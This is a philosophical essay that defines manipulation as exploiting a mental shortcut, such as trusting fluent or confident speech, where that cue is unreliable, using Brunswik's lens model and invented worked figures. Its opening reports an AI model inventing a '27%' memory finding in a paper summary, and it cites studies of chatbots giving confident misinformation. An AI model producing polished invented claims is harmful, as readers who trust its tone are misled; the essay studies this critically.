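# Manipulation as exploiting a mental shortcut where its cue is unreliable

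## Why heuristics make trouble for defining manipulation

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, want or do. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them little choice. Calling an influence manipulative is normally a criticism, but philosophers have no agreed account of which influences are manipulative. One proposal is based on the mental shortcuts people use to judge much of what they hear, such as taking fluent, confident or expert-sounding speech as a sign that a claim is true. On this proposal, an influence is manipulative when it triggers such a shortcut in conditions where the sign is no longer reliable.

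In April 2026 the academic Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarise a research paper he had written. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was actually a qualitative study of poems about environmental change by members of two community groups, and it contained neither the figure nor anything about memory. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, says he caught the error only because the paper was his. The summary was well written and had the tone of an abstract, and an exact percentage makes a claim seem checked. A schoolteacher preparing a talk, who had never seen the paper, might find the summary clear and confident, believe it, and repeat the 27% to a roomful of parents.

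The teacher is invented, but people do often accept wrong answers from AI systems. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 238 people seven reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which was rigged to give a confident wrong answer on some of them. When participants consulted it on those puzzles, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave varied whether the answer was right but not how confident it sounded, so the results don't show how much of the deference was due to tone. Liao and Sundar did vary the assistant's manner in *Chat but Verify*. They had 477 participants ask a health assistant a question, and it returned misinformation. Those who got the chattier version found it more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can beat chemotherapy as a treatment for cancer (McVerry 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools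 help, researchers find*). Chattiness is not the same as confidence or good writing, but it is also a matter of style.

Outside the laboratory, the causes are even less clear. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) describes 24 drivers who detoured to a Tasmanian village for hot springs that exist only in an AI-written article, but nobody recorded why the drivers believed it.

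Nobody threatened the teacher. The only evidence she was given about poetry and memory was the bare assertion, and she was swayed by how it sounded. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

### What a definition has to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who has tried giving Tonya reasons to do what he wants, though she means to do something else. He could now charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, nag her, make her feel guilty, or undermine her confidence until she trusts his advice over her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, and a definition should identify what they have in common. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) adds that the common feature should explain why they count as manipulation rather than some other form of power.

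A definition of manipulation should identify a feature that one can recognise before deciding whether the influence is bad, and that helps explain why it usually is. One lazy definition counts any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion as manipulation. If manipulation is also always wrong, then hardly any influence except rational persuasion is legitimate, which few people would accept. Another easy definition is that manipulation is wrongful influence. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to definitions of this sort (his example is "murder" as wrongful homicide) because they build the moral judgment into the word, when a critic needs some fact about the influence that gives a reason to condemn it.

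The word "manipulation" also covers some things that have little to do with belief. Noggle borrows a story from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man named Smith. Smith climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic takes him in. Smith made the police think he was a suicide risk, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. He also changed the admitting officer's situation so that refusing was no longer a real option, which Noggle calls situational manipulation. A confident paragraph works on beliefs, so from here on we consider only psychological manipulation.

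### Influence that goes around reason

On the bypassing account, influence is manipulative when it bypasses the target's capacity to reason. In the popular legend of subliminal advertising, a message urging people to drink Coke flashes by too fast to notice, and they buy one without thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work this way, but if it did, almost everyone would readily call it manipulation. The account also makes sense of the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion. Rational persuasion works through a person's reasoning, so manipulation should work some other way.

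Several groups that study manipulation by AI systems have adopted this idea. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, and list "exploiting cognitive heuristics or biases" as one way of doing it. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour over long conversations, defines it similarly, as covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts the merits of an argument with the "peripheral cues" that can sway people instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts more weight on the target's failure to fully notice or understand the influence.

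Akbulut and colleagues count how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and they hold that manipulation does some harm even when it changes nobody's mind. The wording of the definition therefore determines which tactics they count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the account sets the bar too high if it counts only influence that bypasses deliberation entirely, as hypnosis and conditioning supposedly do. None of Irving's tactics would then qualify, because Tonya thinks about the guilt or the nagging before she gives in. This objection seems right, since the definition would exclude nearly everything that people complain of as manipulation.

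A less demanding version requires only that the influence escape conscious attention. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers framing well. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and presumably few of them notice the effect of the wording. The definition also ties manipulation to autonomy, because people can't reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed. Nagging and peer pressure are counterexamples, because they can be manipulative even though they are obvious to the target. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intent is hidden even where the influence is not, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting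 one.

A looser definition, on which any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, covers far too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does can move a smoker who already knows the facts, and appeals to the Golden Rule work partly on feeling, but neither is obviously manipulative. The best example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is dressing up for a job interview. One good suit on one day is poor evidence of what the applicant is like the rest of the year, and the applicant wears it to make an impression, but it would be odd to call this manipulation. Broadening "reason" to include emotion doesn't help much, because one then has to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

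Some philosophers no longer claim that manipulation bypasses reasoning, but still think it is disconnected from reasons. Moti Gorin, for example, describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target reasons throughout. This looks like an improvement, but such a theory is hard to test against cases until it specifies which of the many notions of a reason it uses.

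### Trickery and pressure

Trickery accounts treat manipulation as similar to deception but broader. On this view, a manipulator may induce a false belief, as a liar does, but may also induce misplaced guilt or unwarranted suspicion, or draw attention to the wrong thing. Iago's treatment of Othello is a common example. Nagging and emotional blackmail are hard to fit into these accounts because they need not trick anyone.

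Pressure accounts start from those awkward cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug, without being convinced that he should, because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. They call this manipulation, since it is more than persuasion but less than coercion. Most writers who hold pressure accounts claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure. Pressure would not explain Iago, who works mainly by planting suspicions. In Rudinow's definition, manipulation involves either deception or playing on a person's weakness. Others, such as Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover every case.

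Neither family fits the teacher's case well. She is under no pressure to believe the summary. A trickery theorist could point out that she ends up with a false belief. But if the paper really had found a 27% improvement, she would still have believed the summary because of how it sounded, and her belief would have been true. The theorist could answer that she paid too much attention to tone, and would then have to explain how much is too much. If anything went wrong in her case, it seems to lie in how she came to believe the summary, which is what the bypassing account is about.

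### Heuristics and cues

Her route was a heuristic: a mental shortcut that reaches a judgement from one or a few cues instead of weighing all the evidence. A cue is an observable feature from which a person infers something they have not observed. A full restaurant is a cue to good food, and the traveller who passes the empty place next door to join the queue is using a heuristic. A driver can hear that the mechanic named the fault without hesitating. She can't see the gearbox, and wouldn't know what to look for if she could, so she goes by the lack of hesitation. The schoolteacher's cues were polish, an assured tone and a precise number, and what she wanted to know was whether the claim was true. (Akbulut and colleagues use "cue" differently, for a manipulative tactic in a model's output.)

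Heuristics can lead people astray in predictable ways. In framing, for example, people may judge an operation differently when they hear "90% survival" than when they hear "10% fatality", although both describe the same operation. But nobody could manage without shortcuts. To check the summary, the teacher would have to find the paper and read it, and then she would be trusting the paper. Most of what anyone knows about medicine, history or the next town over is something they were told and accepted because of a few signs that the speaker knew the subject.

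### The dilemma

If using a heuristic counts as bypassing reason, nearly all honest testimony would be manipulation. The summary would then have bypassed the teacher's reason, which seems right. But so would a family doctor who tells a patient, plainly and without hedging, that a lump is harmless. He can't read the scan, so he believes her because she is a doctor and sounds certain, and she sounds certain because she knows. Honest testimony nearly always works this way.

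Even if only the deliberate use of a heuristic counts as manipulation, the doctor isn't cleared, because she may choose her firm tone deliberately, knowing that a frightened patient will hear any hedge as bad news. Intent clearly does matter, though. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them, point out that a surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, so some such influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly answers that a man on a packed subway train can't help bumping people, but has no excuse if he uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

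The alternative is to treat following a heuristic as a way of reasoning. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that heuristics respond to reasons, and if he is right, the doctor has not bypassed the patient's reason and has done nothing manipulative. But the same would be true of a surgeon who picks whichever frame will get the consent he wants. It would also be true of cult leaders who use "social proof", the tactic of exploiting people's tendency to follow the crowd. Noggle gives the use of this tactic in Nazi Germany and in Jim Jones's People's Temple as clear examples of manipulation, yet a bypassing account that treats heuristics as reasoning could not count them as manipulation. The trickery account would not obviously cover them either, because, as Noggle points out, there seems to be nothing deceptive about exploiting the tendency to do as others do.

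Sorting heuristics into respectable and disreputable ones probably won't solve the problem. People who argue about nudges have tried something similar, looking for the psychological mechanisms that make a nudge manipulative, and they have reached no consensus. One possible reason is that the same shortcut can appear in both kinds of case. The traveller in the restaurant queue and the follower in the People's Temple may both be following the crowd, so that shortcut can't be what separates them. The word "exploiting", in a definition like that of Akbulut and colleagues, marks a difference between the two but doesn't explain it. One reply is that the difference depends on whether the influence triggers the heuristic where its cue is reliable.

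## What ecological validity is and how to calculate it

The psychologist Egon Brunswik used the term "ecological validity" for a measure of how reliable a cue is. It is the correlation between the cue and the thing a person uses it to judge, which psychologists call the criterion. "Cue validity" is a clearer name for the same measure. For the schoolteacher with the summary, the cue could be fluency, and the criterion would be whether the claim is true. A correlation lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the cue and the criterion go together perfectly, at 0 there is no linear relation between them, and below 0 the criterion tends to be lower when the cue is higher. "Ecological" refers to the environment, meaning the population of situations or messages over which someone calculates the correlation.

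Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, describes a study in which a recorder followed a student through her ordinary day. The recorder stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object and its distance from her. Brunswik used these measurements to calculate the size of the image each object cast on her retina. Image size is a fallible cue to object size, because a cup on the desk and a bus down the road can cast images of the same size. Over 93 situations, the two correlated at 0.70, after he took logarithms because the largest objects were about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. He then changed only which situations he counted. When he left out everything under 10 centimetres, 59 situations remained and the correlation dropped to 0.14. Nobody sees clearly at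 much less than ten inches, so a tiny object always casts a small image, whereas a large one can cast an image of almost any size depending on its distance.

The student's estimates correlated with the true sizes at 0.99 over all 93 situations and only slightly less, at 0.95, over the larger objects, so she can't have been relying on image size alone. How well a cue indicates something is a different quantity from how far a person relies on it.

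### The lens model

Brunswik drew the two quantities on opposite sides of a diagram called the lens model. The criterion is on the left, the person's judgement is on the right, and the cues stand between them like a lens through which the person views something they can't observe directly. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Lines from the criterion to the cues represent cue validity. Lines from the cues to the judgement represent how much each cue moves the person's judgement, which is cue reliance, also called cue utilization by psychologists. An arc joining the judgement directly to the criterion represents accuracy.

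In 1955 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied the model to ten clinical psychologists, who each judged the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots. Hammond also had the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. He could therefore calculate how well each feature went with measured IQ, and how closely each clinician's judgements followed it. The median correlation between judgements and test scores was 0.47. An unimpressive figure like that can have its cause on either side of the lens. The inkblot features may be poor signs of IQ, or the clinicians may be relying on the wrong ones, or using them inconsistently from one patient to the next. (An equation built on the model separates these components.)

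Measuring how much someone relies on a cue is hard when that cue is correlated with others. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of a judge who must predict whether a defendant will abscond on bail. Men may be more likely than women to face charges of sexual offences, so if the judge's decisions vary with the defendant's sex, the judge may be reacting to the charge. Text has the same problem, because fluent answers may also tend to be confident and neatly laid out.

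Researchers have begun to apply the model to AI systems as judges. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats a judgement as a weighted sum of cues and compares the weights that organisations and language models give the same cues. It also cites a meta-analysis showing that people systematically give cues weights that don't match their validity. Researchers have to infer people's reliance on cues from their judgements, but *Represented but misread* (2026) points out that researchers can inspect a language model's internal representations, so they can test separately which cues in a text the model has encoded and which affect its answer.

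The schoolteacher's belief in the summary is some evidence about how much she relies on polish, tone and precise numbers. The validity of those cues depends on what other summaries look like and how many of them are right, so it can't be inferred from her belief.

### The other meaning of "ecological validity"

Most psychologists who use the phrase "ecological validity" today use it in a different sense, to mean how closely an experiment resembles ordinary life or whether its results would hold there. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) list papers that apply it to stimuli, tasks, settings, methods, data and even theories, and complain that researchers seldom say which definition they mean.

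Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, thinks the newer usage confuses cue validity with representative design, another of Brunswik's ideas. This is the principle that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, because results generalise only to the kinds of thing sampled. Psychologists of Brunswik's day would recruit hundreds of people to judge character from faces, but show them only a handful of faces. In the worst case Brunswik cites, a newspaper reported that a crowd failed to tell a railway president from a criminal when the two sat on a stage. A psychologist had offered this as proof that nobody can judge character by appearance, although the crowd had judged only two people. Hammond finds it ironic that psychologists who dismissed representative design now demand "ecological validity", by which they mean roughly what Brunswik had asked for.

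His complaint about the muddle is fair, but the two meanings are connected. The psychologist Martin Orne adapted the phrase for the question of whether findings generalise beyond the laboratory. The validity of the cues inside an experiment affects whether they do. For example, researchers studying how far people trust fluent answers from a chatbot might make half the fluent answers false. Participants who notice may stop trusting fluency before the session ends. Their behaviour would then be a poor guide to what they do at home, where perhaps nine fluent answers in ten are right. Running the experiment in their homes would make it more realistic but would not fix this problem.

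### Ecological rationality

If a cue's validity varies between environments, a heuristic that relies on the cue will work well in some and badly in others. A heuristic is ecologically rational when it suits the environment in which someone uses it. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, says he introduced the term to continue the work of Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since you can't explain how scissors cut by looking at only one blade.

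The recognition heuristic is to bet on the option you have heard of when you have heard of only one of two. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, report that the collective name recognition of tennis novices predicted the winner in 72% of the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, while the experts' seedings did so in 69%. The novices did well because the press writes about people who win. Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, describe settings where the heuristic does badly. Having heard of a Swiss town suggests that it is large but doesn't indicate how far it is from Interlaken. A disease people have heard of is more common than one they haven't only about 60% of the time, because people talk about deadly diseases as well as common ones, and deadly diseases tend to be rare.

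People adjust to some extent how often they follow recognition according to its validity, with a correlation of 0.64 across 11 environments. When asked which of two towns was nearer to Interlaken, they followed recognition no more often than chance. Yet in two of these studies, people whose own recognition was a better guide than other people's did not follow it any more closely. People seem to know roughly which environments suit the heuristic but have little idea how well it works for them personally. Todd and Gigerenzer say it is still unclear how people work out which environment they are in.

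Gigerenzer is one party to a long dispute with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who founded the research programme on heuristics and biases and treated departures from logic and probability theory as errors. Gigerenzer replies that many of these supposed errors work well in the world. The two sides disagree about how often heuristics fail, but both accept that they can. Todd and Gigerenzer grant that people can be led to use a heuristic in an environment that doesn't suit it and make mistakes as a result, which is all that an account of manipulation in terms of unreliable cues requires.

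### Three ways to calculate it

Suppose somebody collects 200 answers written by people and checks each against a trustworthy record. A hundred of the answers are fluent, and 80 of these are true. The other hundred are clumsy, and 50 of these are true. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The simplest measure of fluency's validity is accuracy with the cue minus accuracy without it, which here is 80% minus 50%, or 30 percentage points.

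Brunswik's measure is the correlation. When the cue and the criterion are both yes-or-no matters, one multiplies the number of fluent true answers by the number of clumsy false ones, and subtracts the fluent false answers multiplied by the clumsy true ones. One then divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together (all the fluent, clumsy, true and false answers):

(80 × 50 − 20 × 50) / √(100 × 100 × 130 × 70) ≈ 0.31

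The third measure comes from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), which studies how people choose between two options. The task is to say which of two German cities is larger, using the 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the top league. Among all pairs in which only one city has such a team, that city is the larger one in 87%. In general, if a cue produces R right inferences and W wrong ones, its validity is R/(R+W), and a coin toss would score 0.5.

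To apply this to the answers, we pair each fluent answer with each clumsy one and bet that the fluent one is true. The bet is right in the 80 × 50 = 4,000 pairs where the fluent answer is true and the clumsy one is false, and wrong in the 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs where the reverse holds. We leave out the remaining pairs, where both answers are true or both are false. (This rarely comes up with cities, since two of them almost never have exactly the same population.) The ratio is 4,000/5,000, or 0.8.

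An AI model might give 200 answers, of which 190 are fluent and 10 are clumsy. Of the fluent answers, 133 are true and 57 are false. Of the clumsy ones, 7 are true and 3 are false. Both groups are 70% accurate, so the difference is 0. The correlation is 0 too, because 133 × 3 and 57 × 7 both equal 399. These products are also the numbers of right and wrong bets, so the ratio is 0.5.

Overall, 70% of the AI answers are true, against 65% of the human ones. But fluency doesn't help a reader decide which AI answers to believe or check, because the clumsy ones are as likely to be true as the fluent ones. Among the human answers, half of the clumsy ones are false, so a reader with time to check only some should start with those.

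Fluency is no guide to whether an AI answer is true, because 70% of the fluent answers and 70% of the clumsy ones are true. Someone who looked only at the fluent answers could mistake the model's general accuracy for evidence that fluency is a fairly good sign of truth. The human figures make this mistake easy, because the ratio of 0.8 equals the share of fluent answers that are true. The two match only because exactly half the clumsy human answers are true.

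A cue that is worthless on one of the three measures is worthless on all of them, but the measures can differ on how good a useful cue is. Suppose the people in the first set had written 190 fluent answers and ten clumsy ones, with the same accuracies of 80% and 50%. The difference would still be 30 points and the ratio would still be 0.8, but the correlation would fall from 0.31 to 0.16, because it also depends on how evenly the answers divide into fluent and clumsy. If every answer were fluent, none of the three measures would be defined, because there would be no clumsy answers for comparison. Shaw and Nave's chatbot sounded equally confident whether it was right or wrong, so no one could calculate the validity of confidence from their experiment.

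Gigerenzer and Goldstein deal with this by also reporting the discrimination rate, the share of all pairs in which the cue distinguishes between the options. For judging which of two German cities is larger, being the national capital has a validity of 1.00 but distinguishes only 2% of pairs. Having a university has a lower validity, 0.71, but distinguishes 51%. In the invented example, fluency distinguishes about half of all pairs of human answers and under a tenth of pairs of AI answers.

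A valid cue that applies often may still not improve every kind of decision. If a reader must accept or reject each human answer separately, she is right 130 times out of 200 whether she accepts only the fluent ones or accepts everything. The cue helps when she has to choose between two conflicting answers or decide which to check first. With the AI answers, she is right less often if she accepts only the fluent ones (136 times) than if she accepts everything (140 times).

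### How the result depends on the environment

All of these calculations require first deciding which answers to count. Pachur and colleagues write that the validity of recognition is not defined without a reference class, their term for the environment. They describe an experiment that mixed the 20 largest Swiss cities with 20 small but well-known ski resorts. Recognition is a good sign of size among the cities, but the resorts are famous for their skiing rather than their size. Participants followed recognition in 75% of their choices, compared with 89% in an experiment that used only large cities.

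The same thing happens with the answers. Suppose the reader finds the human and AI answers mixed together on the web, unlabeled. In the combined set of 400, 213 of the 290 fluent answers (73%) are true, as are 57 of the 110 clumsy ones (52%). Fluency is therefore a fairly valid cue for her, but it is useless to someone who knows that an answer came from the model and can set the human answers aside.

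One can also narrow the environment. Suppose half the AI answers are about well-known facts and half are legal citations. On well-known facts the model's wrong answers are clumsy more often than its right ones are. Its clumsy citations are mostly ones it has copied from real documents, awkward abbreviations included, while many of the smooth ones are inventions. The figures could then come out like this, with the two kinds of question adding up exactly to the AI set above:

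| Environment | Fluent answers that are true | Clumsy answers that are true | Difference (points) | Correlation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| AI answers | 133 of 190 | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 213 of 290 | 57 of 110 | 22 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| AI answers, well-known facts | 90 of 95 | 3 of 5 | 35 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| AI answers, legal citations | 43 of 95 | 4 of 5 | −35 | −0.15 | 0.17 |

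The zero for the AI answers as a whole is the result of two strong relations that cancel out. The reader should prefer the fluent answer on well-known facts but the clumsy one on citations. However, narrowing the environment leaves fewer answers in each group. With only five clumsy answers per group, a single answer changes their accuracy by 20 points, so the results of a real study this small would mostly reflect chance.

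Each row of the table gives the correct validity of fluency for one particular environment, not for fluency in general. A definition of manipulation that depends on cue validity therefore has to specify an environment.

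## The proposed definition and the argument for it

On the proposed definition, an influence on someone's beliefs is manipulative when two things are true of it. It works through a mismatch, which means that the person relies on a cue more than its validity in the present environment warrants. And the cue is there because it moves people, not because it indicates truth. This further requirement is the exploitation condition. The argument for the definition has three premises:

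1. Following a valid cue is a way of responding to reasons.
2. Where the cue is not valid, following it is no longer a way of responding to reasons.
3. An influence that works through that failure, and that someone uses because it works, is manipulative.

If all three claims are true, a critic can object to the cult leader's use of social proof without also objecting to everyone who joins a queue outside a restaurant. The critic also need not object to a family doctor who sounds sure about a lump, since the doctor is usually right. The argument gives a sufficient condition for manipulation, but it does not show that all manipulation works this way. A teenager who nags for a phone, for example, is manipulating without exploiting anyone's sense of what is true.

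Nobody seems to have defended exactly this definition in print, and none of the accounts surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rests on cue validity. But most of the definition's parts already appear in the literature on nudges and salesmanship.

### Why following a cue can be reasoning

Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a mental mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind, so it doesn't bypass reasoning as critics of nudges claim. One of his examples is a study in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether to order a CT scan. When the decision was theirs alone, 54% ordered it. When they read that another doctor had ordered a scan that hadn't been done yet, 71% let the order stand rather than cancel it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias because they thought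 only the clinical facts should matter. Levy disagrees, because a colleague's decision to order a scan is some evidence that the patient needs one.

That seems right, as long as a doctor decided to order the scan. If the hospital's software ordered one for everyone, an existing order would not be evidence about this patient, and the specialists who left it in place would not be deferring to a doctor's judgment.

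Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, argues that a process belongs to reasoning only if it "regularly and reliably" supports better deliberation, though perhaps only within its own domain. His main examples concern testimony, which people judge by the speaker's track record, apparent goodwill and motives. Republicans who corrected false rumours about Obama's health reform persuaded liberals and conservatives alike. A Republican has no partisan reason to defend that reform, so the correction is more likely to be right, and listeners who give it extra weight are weighing evidence even if they do so without thinking. Levy's test excludes mechanisms that help people survive but don't track the truth. For example, if false alarms did our ancestors little harm and missed dangers did them a lot, evolution could have produced an alarm that is usually wrong.

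The philosopher Andreas Schmidt defends nudges by a different standard. On his definition, which Douglas quotes in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, a decision is rational to the extent that the person's way of making it lets her "reliably achieve her ends in this type of environment". A heuristic can pass this test even if it is unconscious and ignores relevant information. Douglas suspects that the test is too permissive. He imagines prison cafeteria staff spraying a thirst-inducing hormone into the air so that the prisoners will drink more water. By Schmidt's standard, the spray involves nothing irrational, because thirst normally serves people well and the extra water is good for the prisoners, but it hardly treats them as rational agents.

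A standard based on truth handles this case better. If thirst is a cue to needing water, the spray makes it less reliable, because even a prisoner who has just drunk a litre now feels thirsty. The premise is therefore more plausible if its "reasons" are evidence rather than whatever serves the person's goals.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, treats heuristics as rules for reasoning. A good rule must be one that a person can use in her situation. Sticking with the default is a good rule if an expert chose the default as a recommendation, but a bad one if a seller has ticked the box for the expensive insurance. Parmer also requires flexibility. Someone who generally believes experts should stop believing Dr Smog, who says on television that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, when she has reason to think a cigarette company pays his salary. So following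 a valid cue counts as responding to reasons only if the person would also respond to other evidence.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling objects that Levy hasn't shown that nudges of this kind respect people's autonomy. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, takes the main complaint to be that they can deceive, and answers that people can use any method of changing minds to deceive, including argument. Keeling also imagines a government that requires newspapers to publish articles from a different political perspective. He thinks this fails to treat readers as people who can decide what evidence to give weight to. Levy answers that readers remain free to skip the articles.

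This is a good answer to the charge that heuristics are specially wrong. But Levy grants that an influence can appeal to people's reason and still threaten their autonomy. So although the doctor did not manipulate her patient by using a heuristic, she might still have manipulated him in some other way. Parmer similarly worries that a designer can rely on people to reason well and so guide themselves towards the designer's ends.

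### One wrong answer and a useless cue

Valid cues sometimes mislead. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 fluent human answers were true, so a reader who believes them all will believe 20 falsehoods. She has good evidence each time and is unlucky in 20 cases. A patient whose careful, confident doctor turns out to be wrong about the lump is unlucky in the same way. Both the reader and the patient reason well from a cue that is usually reliable.

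Suppose the reader has learned from these answers to be 80% confident in a fluent answer and 50% confident in a clumsy one. Her reliance on fluency is then 30 percentage points, which equals its validity on the simplest measure. She then turns to the AI answers, where 70% of the fluent answers and 70% of the clumsy ones are true, and keeps her old habit. Fluency now has a validity of 0, but her reliance on it is still 30 points, so the mismatch is 30 points. She is 10 points too confident in the fluent answers and 20 points too suspicious of the clumsy ones.

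She believes some fluent AI answers that are true, but their fluency still gives her no reason to believe them. The schoolteacher would be in the same position if the AI summary had happened to be right. The definition therefore depends on how reliable a cue is across many messages, not on whether one belief is true.

Levy's term "misfire" blurs this distinction. Candidates at the top of a ballot tend to get slightly more votes, and Levy suggests that voters treat the order as an implicit recommendation. He regards this reasoning mechanism as misfiring when officials draw the order by lot, because nobody has then recommended anything. Parmer objects that we need to know more about the mechanism before we can tell what misfiring would be. Cue validity gives one answer. The confident doctor who is wrong once has sent a misleading signal of a generally reliable kind, whereas ballot order drawn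 by lot has no validity in any election.

Levy could reply that voters who are swayed by the order are still reasoning, but from bad inputs, like someone who argues validly from false premises. This is compatible with the argument, which requires only that the voters' response fails to track reasons in this environment, whatever the mechanism's function. Levy accepts that badly chosen defaults and frames give people bad reasons and can undermine their autonomy.

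Whether there is a mismatch depends on which environment one picks. Suppose an impostor in a white coat assures patients that their lumps are harmless. Impostors are rare, so a confident manner may still be a reliable cue across all the people who present themselves as doctors. If that were the relevant environment, his patients would face no mismatch, and the definition would miss one of the clearest cases of manipulation. The environment should therefore be the messages of the influencer in question, or of sources that work in the same way, such as this man's diagnoses or a particular model's summaries of research papers. It can't be as narrow as one message, because a single message has no cue validity. A patient who faces a mismatch may still be reasonable to trust the impostor, since he can't tell which environment he is in.

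### How much the influencer must contribute

The exploitation condition keeps the definition from treating every influence through a mismatch as manipulative. Without it, the definition would be simpler and easy to apply, because one would need to measure only validity and reliance. But a lottery that sets the order of names on a ballot would then count as manipulating voters, and a man who has always spoken in a deep, steady voice and sounds equally sure of everything he says would count as manipulating his listeners.

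Klenk's objection to the hidden-influence theory in *(Online) Manipulation* also applies here. If manipulation requires that the target not notice the influence, then whether it occurs depends on how the target reacts, when it should depend on what the manipulator does. Likewise, if a mismatch were enough, the man with the deep voice would manipulate his trusting neighbour but not his sceptical one, although he said the same words to both in the same voice. Distinguishing trying to manipulate from succeeding doesn't answer the objection, because the man isn't trying to manipulate either neighbour.

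A second version requires that the influencer know about the mismatch. This fits con artists, but it excuses people who never check whether the cue is reliable. Under this version, a salesman who had never wondered whether his pitch was true would not be manipulating anyone until he learned that it was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that a person can manipulate by aiming to get her way while being reckless about how she does it. It also describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend to do so.

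Knowledge isn't sufficient either. An electoral official who has read the research on ballot order still has to put somebody first. If she draws lots, she knowingly runs an election with a mismatch in it, but she manipulates nobody. If she knows the same facts and puts her cousin first because the top place attracts extra votes, she does manipulate the voters.

The exploitation condition separates the two, because the cue is there for its effect on people only in the second case. Two questions test for this. Would the influencer still use the cue if it moved people just as much but had nothing to do with truth? Would she give it up if it still indicated truth but no longer moved anyone? For the official who puts her cousin first, the answer to both questions is yes. The family doctor chooses a firm tone partly for its effect on a frightened patient, but she wouldn't use it for a lump that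 worried her, so the answer to the first is no. For the man with the deep voice, the answer to the second is no, since he would go on talking the same way if nobody believed him.

### Honest and counterfeit signals

The psychologist Robert Cialdini gives the nearest early statement of the idea in *Influence*, his book about how salespeople, fundraisers and others get people to say yes. He lists six features that prompt people to agree without much thought: reciprocation, consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. He thinks people use them because each is normally a reliable sign that agreeing is a good idea. He sees "nothing inherently wrong" with this shortcut as long as the features are reliable.

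Cialdini therefore regards professionals who play fair as allies, and counts as enemies only those who "falsify, counterfeit, or misrepresent the evidence that naturally cues our shortcut responses". An advertiser who truthfully reports that a toothpaste is the best-selling brand gives shoppers useful evidence that they will like it, but one who hires actors to pose as ordinary customers in "unrehearsed" interviews fakes such evidence. Cialdini also objects to bartenders who put their own banknotes in the tip jar at the start of a shift, and to nightclubs that keep a queue outside when there is plenty of room inside.

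He doesn't object to the profit motive. The honest toothpaste advertiser may mention the brand's popularity only because it sells toothpaste, so she could well meet the exploitation condition. Her advertisement still isn't manipulative, because there is no mismatch: popularity is a fair guide to whether people will like the toothpaste, and shoppers give it about the weight it deserves. Without the mismatch requirement, a great deal of honest advertising would count as manipulation.

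Cialdini, however, is telling readers whom to boycott, not defining manipulation, and the people he has in mind produce the false signal themselves. The proposed definition also covers people who exploit a cue that somebody else has made unreliable. Suppose other sellers have flooded a shopping site with fake reviews, so that a five-star rating there is no longer good evidence of quality. On the proposed definition, a seller who has faked nothing can still be manipulating shoppers if she centres her advertising on her own rating because she knows they still trust the stars.

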